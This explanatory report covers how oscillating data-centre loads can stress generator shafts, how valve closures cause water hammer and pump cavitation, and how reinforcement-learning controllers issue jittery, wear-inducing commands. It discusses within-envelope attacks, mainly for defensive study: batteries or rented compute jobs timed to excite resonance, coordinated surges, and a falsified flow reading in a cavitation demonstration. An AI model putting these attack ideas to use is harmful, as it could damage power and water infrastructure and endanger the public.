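Oscillating loads can damage a generator if enough of the oscillation reaches it at a frequency its shaft is sensitive to. A related kind of resonance broke turbine-generator shafts in 1970 and 1971, and in recent years data centres and other electronic loads have set off oscillations on the grids of Virginia and Texas. There seems to be no public report that these recent oscillations damaged a generator, and no confirmed attack of this kind. But unlike in the Aurora test, an attacker wouldn't need to control a breaker or anything else at the power station.

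### Slow swings and twisting shafts

A load that rises and falls regularly causes a forced oscillation, which lasts as long as the load keeps cycling. The oscillation's effect depends largely on its frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

Generators swing against one another at frequencies up to about 2.5 Hz. Each rotor keeps in step with the grid on average but runs slightly ahead and then slightly behind, as if springs joined it to the other rotors. According to *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026), swings below about 1 Hz involve groups of generators at opposite ends of a long transmission system, while those between 1 and 2.5 Hz involve generators close together, such as units in the same plant.

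These slow swings mainly threaten the grid, because they can make generators or lines disconnect. Arc furnaces, smelters and particle accelerators caused similar problems decades ago. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) simulated data centres on three test networks and found that a large enough fluctuation in load can make the swings grow without limit, even on a network that recovers from small disturbances.

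From about 5 Hz upwards, the shaft itself can twist. A large steam unit has several heavy rotors in a line, and the lengths of shaft between them act as stiff springs. Each pattern in which the rotors twist against one another is a torsional mode with its own natural frequency. A simple machine has only two masses, a turbine with inertia Jₜ and a generator with inertia J₉, joined by a shaft of stiffness K. Its single torsional mode has the frequency

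f = (1/2π) √(K(1/Jₜ + 1/J₉)).

A stiffer shaft raises the frequency, and heavier masses lower it. Hydroelectric units often have one important mode, at perhaps 6 to 17 Hz. Steam units have more rotors, so they have several modes, commonly between 15 and 50 Hz.

### Why the terminals show so little

In a hypothetical example, a 500-megawatt (MW) machine has a turbine and generator of equal inertia, and a torsional mode at 20 Hz with a damping ratio of 0.1%. Its electrical output starts to vary by 1 MW either side of the average, which is 0.2% of its rating.

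At a few hertz, the turbine and generator speed up and slow down together. The shaft only has to accelerate the turbine, so it carries half the change in torque. At 20 Hz, resonance multiplies that half by 500 (one over twice the damping ratio, as with the carriage on its spring). The shaft torque then varies above and below its average by the equivalent of 250 MW, or half its rated value.

The oscillating torque in the shaft has little effect at the generator's terminals, because the shaft is so stiff that even a large torque twists it only slightly. With typical inertia, the generator's speed would vary by about 0.1%. Relays that monitor voltage, current or frequency might not react.

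The light damping also makes the resonance slow to build and narrow in frequency. The torque in this shaft takes about 24 seconds to reach 95% of its final size. If the load's frequency is off by 0.2 Hz, the response is about a tenth as large. An oscillation whose frequency drifts therefore produces much less torque than one that stays on the torsional mode.

A steady oscillation at 20 Hz puts the shaft through 1.7 million stress cycles a day, so the shaft can last only if the stress stays below its endurance limit. In *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*, Zhang and Rose (2026) give the example of a shaft that can endure torque variations of 10% of its rating. If resonance amplifies the variations tenfold, a 100 MW generator can tolerate a continuous variation of only 1 MW at its terminals. Shamseldein and colleagues also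 warn that sustained fluctuations above 1 to 2% of a generator's rating could make parts fail early.

### The broken shafts at Mohave

Resonance with a power line, not an oscillating load, caused the best-known shaft failures. In 1970 and 1971, a turbine-generator shaft broke at the Mohave power station in Nevada. The station sent its power over a long line with series capacitors, which cancel part of the line's impedance so it can carry more power.

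A line with series capacitors has a natural electrical frequency. At Mohave, that frequency interacted with a torsional mode of the generator's shaft. The oscillating current twisted the shaft, and the twisting strengthened the oscillation in the current. Engineers call this subsynchronous resonance because it happens below the grid's frequency of 60 Hz. Nobody sent a harmful command, and each part of the system was operating normally.

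Zhang and Rose, who work for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, cite Mohave as an example of how repeated variations in torque can damage a generator. Mohave is good evidence that an electrical oscillation can break a large shaft. But the resonance there was self-reinforcing, whereas an oscillation forced by a load stops growing once damping removes energy as fast as the load adds it. We therefore can't infer from Mohave how large a load's oscillation would have to be to break a shaft.

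### Oscillations in Virginia and Texas

The Virginia oscillation began one summer night in an area with many data centres. Staff at three substations noticed flickering. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025), a team from the utility Dominion Energy and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, found that the voltage was oscillating at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz. Four nearby hydroelectric units had gone offline just beforehand, weakening the local grid. The oscillation lasted about two hours and disappeared soon after a change to the setting of a voltage-regulating device.

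The source was probably the data centres' uninterruptible power supplies, the battery-backed systems that protect their computers. The controls in these power supplies can work well on a strong grid but become unstable on a weaker one. Mishra and colleagues had to infer this from measurements because the utility had no accurate model of its customers' equipment.

A large electronic load in Texas caused a 23 Hz oscillation in October 2024. According to *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026), the load had grown to about 330 MW over the previous week, and its power was varying by 25 MW from peak to peak. The load then suddenly dropped by about 300 MW. In tests a week later, the variation reached 50 MW. *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) reports that data centres and cryptocurrency mines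 make up over 90% of the large loads that ERCOT has approved or connected.

This load was on a strong grid, with no lines out of service. The oscillation appeared when the load drew more than about 320 MW and stopped when it drew less. Fan and colleagues trace it to the controls that hold a steady voltage inside the load's power supplies. When the load draws more current, the grid voltage at its connection falls slightly. After a small delay, the controls respond by drawing still more current. This effect grows with the square of the current, so a load can be stable at moderate power but oscillate near its maximum.

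Fan and colleagues reproduced the oscillation in a simulation, using a model of a cryptocurrency miner because they had no model of the load itself. They also had to tune the controls to get the right frequency, so the close match supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. The oscillation did not return after a firmware upgrade.

The first measurements in Texas put the oscillation at 7.5 Hz, but it was actually 23 Hz. Grid monitors often store only 30 samples a second, which is too few to measure a 23 Hz oscillation correctly. An engineer relying on the 7.5 Hz figure would have checked the wrong torsional modes. According to ERCOT's *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* (2026), monitors may need more than 30 samples a second to capture such oscillations.

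The lack of reported damage is only mildly reassuring. Fatigue is hard to find without an inspection, and nobody seems to have published torque measurements from a nearby shaft during either event. The Virginia case is also a poor test, because the four hydroelectric units had already stopped and the oscillation was mainly in the voltage. The Texas case is more worrying, because the power oscillated at a frequency within the range of steam turbines' torsional modes.

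### Could AI training wear out a shaft?

Both oscillations came from unstable controls, but a data centre's power draw can also oscillate during normal operation. When thousands of processors train an AI model together, they all compute for a moment and then pause to exchange results. Shamseldein and colleagues put the resulting power swings at tens of megawatts to more than 100 MW, with frequencies from a fraction of a hertz to tens of hertz.

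Two studies from 2026 estimated the effect on generator shafts. Both rely on simulation and calculation, with no measurements on a working generator.

In *Assessing Risks of Hydro-Generator Shaft Fatigue from Data Center Load Oscillations*, Chatterjee, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) modelled hydroelectric units as two masses on a shaft. They based two of the units on machines at the Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State, one rated at 60 MVA and the other at 715 MVA. Each ran at about 80% of its power while a nearby data centre's load oscillated at exactly the unit's torsional frequency. The power at the terminals varied by about 3 MW for the smaller unit and 50 MW for the larger.

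They converted the torque into stress and compared it with the fatigue strength of the steel, using the Goodman relation to allow for the steady load. The safety factors were 5.9 for the smaller unit and 3.8 for the larger one. A factor below 1 would mean the shaft could eventually fail from fatigue.

These margins are comfortable but uncertain. The shaft data come from a 1979 report, and later refurbishment may have changed the machines. The steel properties are typical values because the real ones are not public. The calculation uses the surface stress of a plain hollow shaft, so a groove or a sharp change in diameter would reduce the margin. Damping from the water around the turbine is hard to estimate, and a modest reduction in it made the resonance much stronger in the model.

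*DC-TORQ* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied turbine generators with longer chains of rotors and found far more worrying results. In a standard test system with one generator and a series-compensated line, a 50 MW data centre varied its power by 1 MW either side of the average. At the worst frequency, this made the shaft torque swing above and below its average by 1.6 to 1.9 times the rated torque, depending on the method of calculation.

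They then simulated a network of ten generators, using shaft data from three real units. A data centre whose load varied by 20 MW either side of its average produced a peak-to-peak torque of up to 3.4 times the rated value, which took about 20 seconds to build up. Assuming a shaft can endure variations of 10% of its rated torque, the largest safe variation in the load was 1.2 MW at the worst frequency, and hundreds or even thousands of megawatts at frequencies away from the torsional modes.

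The two studies differ so much mainly because they examine different machines. The damping ratios in the ten-generator network were between 0.003 and 0.2%, while Chatterjee and colleagues' figures for hydroelectric units imply ratios somewhat above 1%. Hydroelectric turbines are also light compared with their generators, accounting for only about 5 to 12% of the total inertia in that study. The shaft therefore carries a small share of any change in electrical torque, which leaves a smaller torque for resonance to amplify. Chatterjee and colleagues found that units with relatively heavy turbines, often of the propeller-like Kaplan design, may be more vulnerable.

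The torques that Tang and colleagues calculated show which machines and frequencies need a closer look, but they are not predictions of failure. Tang and colleagues assumed that the load holds one exact frequency and that the machine keeps running. They note that estimating fatigue damage would require a separate calculation based on the shaft's material and loading history.

### A battery that pushes at the wrong moment

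An attacker might try to cause the same kind of oscillation on purpose. A grid battery is an obvious candidate because it can switch quickly between charging and discharging, both of which are permitted actions. If the battery stayed within its power limits and the oscillation eventually cracked a generator shaft, this would be a within-envelope attack. The damaged generator would belong to someone else, and the battery's controls don't monitor its condition.

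Li, Zhang and Kirschen (2022), in *Cyber-Physical Attack Leveraging Subsynchronous Resonance*, simulated this with a battery whose power varied by just 1 MW, on a small network with four generators each producing about 700 MW. At some frequencies, the difference in speed between parts of the shaft was up to 2.9 times the generator's own deviation from normal speed. An operator who looked only at the terminals would therefore underestimate the movement inside the machine.

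Li and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that such an attack could ultimately destroy a large generator. The ratio of 2.9 compares two small movements but doesn't indicate the size of either. They didn't calculate the stress in the shaft or how long it would last. They also chose a low damping value and assumed that the attacker knew the structure and data of the whole power system, which they admit is difficult in practice.

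### Computing jobs that add up

A data centre that rents out its computers has many customers, whose power use should largely average out. In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether it does by measuring a processor's power use during AI training and using the results to model a whole facility.

| How the training jobs share the facility | Swing in total power, peak to peak |
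|---|---|
| One job does all the training | 58% of the average |
| Many jobs run at evenly spread rates | 12% |
| Three large jobs draw 40% of the power, alongside many small ones | 29% |

Alexakis and colleagues consider the arrangement with three large jobs the most realistic. Nobody coordinates the jobs, but they repeat their cycles at similar rates and drift in and out of step every few seconds. When they are in step, their power swings add up. Jobs with exactly the same rate keep the same offset from each other, so the total swing depends on when each one started.

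An attacker who rents many machines could deliberately align the jobs running on them. Each job would look like ordinary, if inefficient, AI training, and limiting each machine's power would not stop the attack. Limiting how much one customer can rent would help only if the attacker couldn't use several accounts.

Alexakis and colleagues also tested the idea, with permission, on one of the world's 20 most powerful supercomputers. They varied the load on only a few of its processors and measured the voltage in their laboratory, about a kilometre away. The voltage there oscillated by 0.2 volts from peak to peak, which would be less than 0.1% of a 230-volt supply. The supercomputer's batteries and flywheels may have absorbed some of the variation. The test shows that coordinated computing can affect the grid outside the building, but not that it can harm anything there.

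The larger effects come from simulation. In a network with 16 generators, a data centre with an average load of 420 MW made one generator swing about nine times as far as a simple linear model predicted. The generator's controls normally damp such swings, but they had reached their limits. Alexakis and colleagues had reduced this generator's inertia by 30% to make the effect clearer, so the figure probably overstates the effect on a typical generator.

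The tested processor could not follow power changes faster than about 5 Hz, which suggests that rented computers are better suited to causing slow swings between generators than to exciting torsional modes directly. Abrupt power changes also contain weaker components at higher frequencies, and Krajacic and colleagues note that these might excite torsional modes if the swings are large enough.

### Detection and rescheduling

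Alexakis and colleagues propose that data centres identify the jobs causing the oscillation and change their timing. Their method calculates how much of the facility's oscillation would disappear without each job. A job scores highly if its power swings are large and in step with the rest. In a simulation with 5,040 groups of processors, the method ranked all 3,455 groups belonging to the three large jobs above every other group.

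The method can't distinguish a customer who means harm from one whose jobs oscillate by accident, because the oscillations look the same. The remedy is the same either way. The data centre first slows the jobs slightly so that they oscillate at the same frequency, then delays some of them so that one job's peaks coincide with another's troughs.

For 100 simulated jobs running in step, rescheduling reduced the average size of the oscillation from 30.7 to 4.6 MW. For the three large jobs, the average fell only from 26.6 to 17.3 MW, although the part in the most dangerous frequency range fell by 88%. When the jobs' cycle lengths varied by about 10%, rescheduling still removed 40 to 50% of the oscillation's energy.

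Another test of the method used 20 real computers connected to a simulation of the Saudi grid, which scaled their 9 kilowatts up to a gigawatt. Rescheduling reduced the oscillation in the load by 84% and the frequency swing at a simulated generator by 70%. However, it slows some computing. In another simulation, with two large data centres, one had to run 6% slower. A data centre must also be able to measure and delay its customers' jobs, which some customers may not accept.

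### Location, damping and scale

Whether an oscillating load endangers generators depends on where it connects to the grid. When Tang and colleagues moved their simulated data centre to each of 29 points on the network, the highest peak-to-peak shaft torque ranged from 2.5 to 11.5 times the rated value. The most stressed generator also changed with location, so checking only the nearest one could miss the problem.

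A real case in Virginia had a much milder result. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) investigates power swings of 10 to 15 MW that occurred in July 2025. A 100 MW data centre caused them by cycling its load at 0.4 Hz, though operators had suspected that a line outage had made the grid unstable. Most of the swing travelled along one line to a large substation, where it spread over several others. The nearest power station, with four gas turbines and a capacity of 700 MW, showed no noticeable response.

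That cycle was too slow to excite a torsional mode directly, so it isn't evidence that shafts are safe from faster cycles. The same data centre had cycled at 0.7 Hz the previous summer and most often cycled at 0.2 Hz. A study done when a load first connects may therefore not cover how it behaves a year later.

Damping is just as hard to determine. Zhang and Rose report that generator owners can't say exactly how much variation in torque their machines can tolerate. Shamseldein and colleagues report that manufacturers often keep detailed shaft data private. Grid operators have begun to propose limits on how much a large load may oscillate, but without these figures they have to choose between a strict limit that may be unnecessary and a looser one that may not protect every machine.

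Accidental oscillations are a more plausible threat than deliberate ones because of the size of the loads involved. The Texas load varied unintentionally by up to 50 MW, while the supercomputer test barely changed the voltage a kilometre away. An attacker would need control of a large load, a vulnerable generator close enough to respond, and an oscillation that stays near the right frequency. A faulty control system in a large data centre already controls a large load, and by chance it could be close enough to a vulnerable generator and oscillate near the right frequency.

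## Why can ordinary valve and pump movements damage pipes and pumps?

Ordinary valve and pump movements can damage pipes and pumps because the liquid carries the effects of each movement to other equipment. The equipment that breaks may be far from the device that received the command, as with oscillating loads on a grid. Stopping the flow too quickly sends a pressure wave through the pipe that can burst it within seconds. Running a pump with too little liquid damages it more slowly.

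### How a closing valve makes a pressure wave

A kilometre of water in a pipe half a metre wide weighs almost 200 tonnes. When a valve at the end closes, the water next to it stops first. The water behind runs into this stopped water, compressing it and slightly stretching the pipe. The boundary between stopped and moving water travels back along the pipe as a pressure wave. Engineers call this water hammer because it sometimes makes a hammering noise. It is often the strongest load a pipeline has to bear, according to *Water Hammer in Pumped Sewer Mains* (Larsen, 2012).

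The Joukowsky relation gives the size of the pressure rise:

Δp = ρaΔv,

where ρ is the density of the liquid, a is the speed of the wave and Δv is the change in the speed of the flow. In one second, the wave stops a column of liquid of length a. The column has a mass of ρa for each square metre of the pipe's cross-section, so stopping it takes a force of ρaΔv per square metre, which is the pressure.

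Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and the wave speed in a steel pipe is typically about 1,200 metres per second. Stopping a flow of 1 metre per second, which is slower than walking pace, therefore raises the pressure by 1.2 million pascals, or 12 bar. Plastic pipes stretch more easily, which slows the wave to 300 to 500 metres per second. The same stop then adds only 3 to 5 bar, but plastic is much weaker than steel.

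The water on the other side of the valve keeps moving away, so the pressure there drops. If it drops almost to a vacuum, the water boils and forms pockets of vapour. The columns of water separated by these pockets can then collide, and Neutrium's *Joukowsky equation* states that the resulting pressure often exceeds the value from the formula. The vacuum can also crush a thin-walled pipe. Larsen calculates that one plastic pipe rated for 6 bar of internal pressure can safely withstand only about nine-tenths of a full vacuum, even without soil pressing on it.

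### When is a closure sudden?

The wave reflects from the far end of the pipe and returns to the valve, where it lowers the pressure. In a pipe of length L, the round trip takes 2L/a. LMNO Engineering, which publishes hydraulic calculations, treats a closure as instantaneous if it takes no longer than this. A closure this fast raises the pressure at the valve by the full Joukowsky amount. If the flow slows evenly over a longer time T, the rise is about 2L/(aT) times the full amount.

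The table applies this to a valve that stops a flow of 1 metre per second evenly over five seconds, in steel pipes of different lengths.

| Length of pipe | Return time of the wave | Pressure rise |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0.1 s | 0.24 bar |
| 600 m | 1 s | 2.4 bar |
| 3 km | 5 s | 12 bar |
| 12 km | 20 s | 12 bar |

A rate limit that makes the valve take five seconds to close is therefore more than enough for the shortest pipe but useless for the two longest. An engineer could not tell this from examining the valve alone.

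### The same valve at a different hour

The flow matters as much as the length of the pipe. In *Structural Vulnerability Assessment of Water Distribution Networks under Valve Closure Transients*, Ayala Lozano (2026) simulated 200 valve closures on a calibrated model of a water network, covering 20 valves, two times of day and five ways of closing. The table gives results for one valve at 11 in the morning, when demand was high. Pressures are in metres of water above atmospheric pressure (10 metres is about 1 bar).

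| How the valve closed | Highest pressure upstream | Lowest pressure downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily over 15 s | 54 m | Near vacuum |
| Steadily over 40 s | 43 m | Near vacuum |
| Steadily over 80 s | 36 m | −2 m |
| In two stages over 55 s | 22 m | 12 m |

For the fastest closure, the model calculated a downstream pressure of −25 metres, which is physically impossible because water would have boiled at about −10 metres.

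The two-stage closure was the gentlest, although it took less time than the slowest steady one. The valve moved through 80% of its travel in the first 10 seconds and took another 45 for the rest. Slowing the valve for the last part works because a valve typically restricts the flow very little until it is nearly shut. Most of the pressure change in the 80-second closure also came near the end.

A single rate limit can't make use of this, because the first stage of the gentlest closure was faster than the 15-second closure. A limit strict enough to prevent the most harmful movement in the table would also have prevented the least harmful one.

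At three in the morning, water flowed through the valve at a third of its daytime speed. The same 15-second closure raised the upstream pressure to only 35 metres, and the downstream pressure never fell below atmospheric. A fixed limit based on a test at night would therefore have been too loose during the day.

The surges also reached pipes far from the valves. The greatest stresses were in steel pipes, which could easily bear them, while the pipe closest to failure was made of asbestos cement. Stress in that pipe peaked at more than three times the allowable value after a 15-second closure and about 1.3 times after a two-stage closure. Ayala Lozano used typical strengths for each material, so these ratios are better for comparing pipes than for predicting which will burst.

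Trapped air makes surges harder to predict. Larsen explains that large air pockets can weaken a surge, while smaller ones can strengthen it. In sewer mains, air builds up during dry weather, when the pumps run only briefly, and a long rainy period flushes it out. Stopping the same pump can therefore cause a different surge from one week to the next. Larsen adds that standard simulations often underestimate the highest pressure because they ignore these pockets.

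### Several changes at once

Pressure waves from different places in a pipe network can reinforce or weaken each other when they meet. Zeidan and Ostfeld (2022), in *Hydraulic Transient Assault Capabilities in Water Distribution Systems*, simulated deliberate surges to find out how much harm they could do. The pressure at a given place depended strongly on the relative timing of the surges, and the worst combinations could cause severe damage or put the system out of use. Limiting each valve or pump individually does not control this timing.

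Zeidan and Ostfeld intended their method to help utilities find and protect the vulnerable parts of their networks. Their results come from a simulated case study and don't show that an attacker could easily achieve the same effect. A real attacker would need to control suitable devices and know the network well.

Protection against accidental surges may not cover combinations of events. *Identifying Worst Transient Cases and Optimizing Surge Protection for Existing Water Networks* (2025) examined sudden increases in water demand on a standard test network based on New York's supply tunnels. Earlier studies had chosen extra pipes to protect the network against the single worst event. When demand rose at two places at once, this protection failed in 39% of cases if only pressures at the ends of the pipes were counted, and in 91% if pressures along the pipes were counted too.

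Protection designed for eight critical cases also worked for all the others, but the extra pipes cost up to 74% more than in the earlier designs. Slowing the change in demand was cheaper, because the network needed no pipes beyond those required for normal service if demand rose gradually over about 260 seconds.

*Water Distribution Network performance and device placement location schemes assessment* (Dimas, Nikolopoulos and colleagues, 2023) also simulates many valve closures and pipe bursts, partly to judge where utilities should place sensors. *Optimal Pipe Network Sensor Layout Design for Hydraulic Transient Event Detection* (Zecchin, Do and colleagues, 2022) studies how to place sensors to locate the source of a surge. Sensors can't stop the first surge, but they can help operators find its cause before another one occurs.

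### The pipeline rupture at Bellingham

In June 1999 a gasoline pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, after a valve closed about 37 kilometres away. The fuel ran into a creek and caught fire, killing two ten-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man. This was an accident, and the valve that closed was a safety device.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2002), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how it happened. The shut-off valve protected a new terminal, which could withstand less pressure than the pipeline. If the pressure in the terminal reached 48 bar, the valve would stop the flow in about 60 seconds. A relief valve should have released the excess first, but its supplier had configured it for a much lower pressure. Employees noticed that it opened too early and tried to fix this with a new spring, but it was identical to the old one. Their adjustment left the relief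 valve unreliable. The shut-off valve then repeatedly closed when it shouldn't have, and the company didn't fix the cause.

On the day of the accident, an operator was redirecting the fuel to another customer when the control computers stopped responding, probably because a colleague was adding records to the live database. The operator couldn't start a pump that would have relieved the pressure. The valve closed, and according to the board's full *Pipeline Accident Report*, the pressure just upstream of it rose from 15 to 103 bar in about a minute. Two pumping stations further upstream shut down within seconds of the closure, but the pipe had already burst or was about to.

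The 60-second closure was sudden by the return-time rule. At a typical wave speed of about 1,000 metres per second, a wave would have needed 37 seconds to reach the point of the rupture and more than a minute to get there and back.

Whether a surge ruptures a pipe also depends on the pipe's condition. In a computer model, the pressure at the rupture was 99 bar, well below the 138 bar that the board's chairman gave as the line's rating in Oil & Gas Journal's *Investigations continue on Olympic pipeline gasoline spill*. Construction work had gouged the pipe five years earlier. Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB blames fatal accident on company error* reports that investigators concluded an undamaged pipe would probably have survived.

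The Washington Administrative Code's *Overpressure protection* (2002) requires pipeline companies in the state to analyse possible surges and keep surge pressure within 110% of the maximum operating pressure. It limits the pressure rather than the movement of any one valve.

### Slower damage from surges and bubbles

A surge too weak to burst a pipe can still wear it out through fatigue, and a sewer main may go through one to ten million pressure swings over 50 years. Larsen describes measurements on a Danish sewer main about three kilometres long. When its two pumps stopped, the pressure fell slightly below atmospheric, then jumped to 75 metres of head about half a minute later. Starting and stopping the pumps was part of normal operation, but the plastic pipe could not tolerate such large swings indefinitely. Engineers installed a tank of compressed air, which reduced the swings to an acceptable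 level.

Cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form in a liquid and then collapse, can slowly damage pumps. If the pressure at a pump's inlet is too low, the liquid boils there even when it is cold. The bubbles collapse as they reach higher pressure inside the pump, and each collapse sends out a small shock wave. Over time, these shocks pit the blades of the impeller, the spinning wheel that drives the liquid. The vibration can also damage seals and bearings.

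Whether a pump cavitates depends on more than its speed. The minimum safe inlet pressure depends on the flow, and the actual pressure depends on the valves and pipes upstream. Temperature also matters because water at 20 °C boils when the pressure falls to about 2% of normal air pressure, while water at 80 °C boils at nearly 50%. A pump that runs safely at one speed can therefore begin to cavitate at the same speed if the water gets hotter or an upstream valve partly closes.

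### Krotofil's demonstration

At the Black Hat security conference, Krotofil (2017, *Evil Bubbles*) made an industrial pump on a test rig cavitate by manipulating a valve upstream. The pump had no electronic connection to the valves on either side of it. Breaking the pump would have taken much longer, but the demonstration showed that separating a pump from the network doesn't fully protect it if an attacker can manipulate a valve on the same pipe.

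Plants may often protect important pumps more strictly than valves because valves seem less valuable and are easier to work around when they fail, according to Krotofil in Fox Business' *Evil, Metal-Destroying Bubbles Are Hackers' New Best Friends*.

Krotofil also showed how operators could notice the attack. Pressure, temperature and vibration sensors on the pump revealed that it was cavitating. The simulated attacker had falsified the flow reading to show about 200 litres a minute, but the pressure the pump was adding to the water matched a flow of only about 80. The pump's symptoms could also indicate which valve was responsible. Krotofil stressed that monitoring systems supply the data for such checks but don't detect attacks by themselves.

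Without readings from the pump, an attacker wouldn't know how badly it was cavitating or how long it would last. Krotofil had met a related problem in earlier work on a simulated chemical plant, where disturbances spread through the process and set off alarms elsewhere. Krotofil classed attacks of this kind, including those using water hammer, as "boutique attacks" that need precise engineering and a lot of time.

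An attack that keeps the valve within its permitted range but eventually causes the pump to fail is a within-envelope attack. If the attacker also falsifies the flow reading, the attack involves deception.

### Protection against surges

The most direct protection is to change the flow more slowly. Larsen considers gradual changes in pump speed the most efficient and flexible method, and writes that a long enough ramp can almost eliminate water hammer. However, a ramp gives no protection in a power failure, and an attacker who controls the drive may be able to shorten it. A valve actuator whose gearing physically prevents fast movement avoids both problems. But it must be slow enough for the longest pipe and the highest flow, which may make it too slow to isolate a leak. A two-speed actuator can reduce this conflict by slowing down only for the last part of the closure.

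Other devices absorb or release the surge. Most of them keep working when the control system fails or someone misuses it.

| Device | How it helps | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pump flywheel | Keeps the pump turning for longer after the motor stops | It takes up space, complicates starting and helps less on long pipes |
| Air vessel | Compressed air pushes water into the pipe when pressure drops and cushions a rise | It needs the right amount of air, and works poorly on long, flat pipelines |
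| Surge tank | Water flows between the pipe and an open tank | The tank must be taller than the height to which the pressure can lift the water |
| Relief valve | Releases liquid above a set pressure | It doesn't prevent a vacuum, and fails if someone configures it wrongly |
| Air valve | Lets air in when the pressure falls below atmospheric | Air left in the pipe can cause a severe surge at the next start |

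In one of Larsen's examples, a 238-kilowatt pump and its motor store only enough energy to keep pumping for about half a second. The pressure wave in a three-kilometre steel pipe takes five seconds to return, so a flywheel would have to store many times that energy to make the stop gradual.

*Multi-Objective Optimization of Surge Control Devices in Water Networks* (Salfety and Ostfeld, 2026) reports that a well-adjusted relief valve can reduce surge peaks by 40 to 60%, and a well-sized air vessel by up to 30%. Better protection usually requires larger or faster devices, which cost more. The paper's method simulates many combinations of devices and finds those for which no alternative is both cheaper and safer. The results depend on which surges the designer chooses to simulate.

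Air vessels also keep the pressure high just beyond a stopped pump, which pushes water back towards the pump. The non-return valve, which lets water flow only one way, may then slam shut and cause another surge.

Interlocks can prevent harmful combinations of valve and pump movements that single-device limits allow. For example, an interlock could keep a valve open until the pump feeding it has slowed down, or let only one large valve move at a time. The designer has to know which devices affect one another, and the interlock needs correct readings and must still allow emergency shutdowns. Krotofil argues that engineers should base safety and security zones on the physical process as well as the network, because equipment on separate networks can share the same liquid.

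An interlock that slowed the upstream pumps before the valve closed might have reduced the surge at Bellingham. The NTSB judged that the operator might have done much the same by hand if the control system had been working.

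## Do learned controllers wear out equipment without an attacker?

Learned controllers can wear out equipment without an attacker, because their training usually rewards good results and ignores the wear their commands cause. Researchers have repeatedly measured needless switching and jitter in these controllers. But no one seems to have published a measurement of a real plant wearing out sooner under one, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

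### Why learned controllers prefer extremes

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a function that takes the latest measurements and returns a command. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to raise the expected total of future rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. If a cooling plant's reward depends only on its energy use, a policy that starts and stops a compressor every ten minutes scores as well as a steady one that uses the same energy.

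Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why such rewards often lead to all-or-nothing commands. Suppose the reward depends only on the state of the plant, and the plant responds in proportion to the command a, which can be anything from −1 to 1. At each moment, the best command is the one that maximizes

qa,

where q measures how much a small positive push would improve future rewards. If q is positive, the best command is 1, and if q is negative, it is −1. An intermediate command can be best only when q is exactly zero. Engineers call this bang-bang control.

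Penalizing actuator use changes the result. With a penalty of a², the best command maximizes qa − a², so a = q/2 whenever that value is within the permitted range. A penalty proportional to the size of the command only adds zero as a third choice.

Seyde and colleagues then tested four common learning algorithms on simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and running on four legs. Controllers restricted to the two extremes of the command range generally performed about as well as ordinary controllers, which could use any value in the range. In several tasks, the ordinary controllers also used mostly extreme commands. A robot's body smooths out abrupt commands, so its movements can look normal while its motors and gears still receive the jolts.

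Learned controllers can issue oscillating commands even on a trivial problem. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained controllers to bring a single number to a target, with no noise or complicated dynamics. The ideal command was the difference between the target and the current number. The trained controllers instead behaved almost like a two-way switch, so their commands oscillated around the target.

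Part of the cause may be exploration, in which the algorithm tries commands with uncertain results. Extreme commands take a machine into more unfamiliar states, which can speed up learning. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the algorithms learn to oscillate early in training and then fail to find anything better.

### Why their commands jitter

A learned controller can also send a stream of small, rapid changes to its commands that do nothing useful. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) attributes this jitter to policies that react too strongly to small changes in their measurements. Many algorithms train the policy using their own estimates of future reward, and errors in those estimates can push it towards extreme commands.

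Suppose a temperature reading fluctuates by 0.1 °C because of sensor noise. If the policy moves a valve by 50 percentage points per degree, the noise alone moves the valve by 5 points, perhaps every second. A badly tuned PID controller can do the same, but an engineer can see its sensitivity in its settings and reduce it. A neural network's sensitivity varies between states, so a test at one operating point may miss the problem.

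Simulators can also hide jitter, because a simulated valve has no friction and never wears unless someone models these effects. Mysore and colleagues studied Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller for a small drone. It followed the pilot's commands well in simulation, but on the real drone its oscillating motor commands could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable.

Jitter is still a problem. In *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) call it a critical bottleneck for real-world use and write that it can drastically shorten the life of equipment. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) make a similar claim about wear. But the experiments in both papers measure controller performance and command smoothness, not how quickly any part wears out.

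### Penalties on changes of command

A common remedy is to penalize jitter during training. The method of Mysore and colleagues replaces the ordinary training objective J with

J − λ₁‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ₂‖π(sₜ) − π(s′)‖,

where π(s) is the policy's command in state s, the states sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are one step apart, and s′ is a copy of sₜ with a little random noise added. The term with λ₁ penalizes changes of command from one step to the next, and the term with λ₂ penalizes sensitivity to noise. The designer chooses the two weights.

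Mysore and colleagues tested the method on a real drone. Their roughness score rises with the size and frequency of oscillations in the motor commands.

| Controller | Average current | Average tracking error | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional PID | 8.1 A | 5.0° per second | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 22.9 A | 5.2° per second | 4.3 |
| Penalty on successive commands only | 7.6 A | 7.8° per second | 1.1 |
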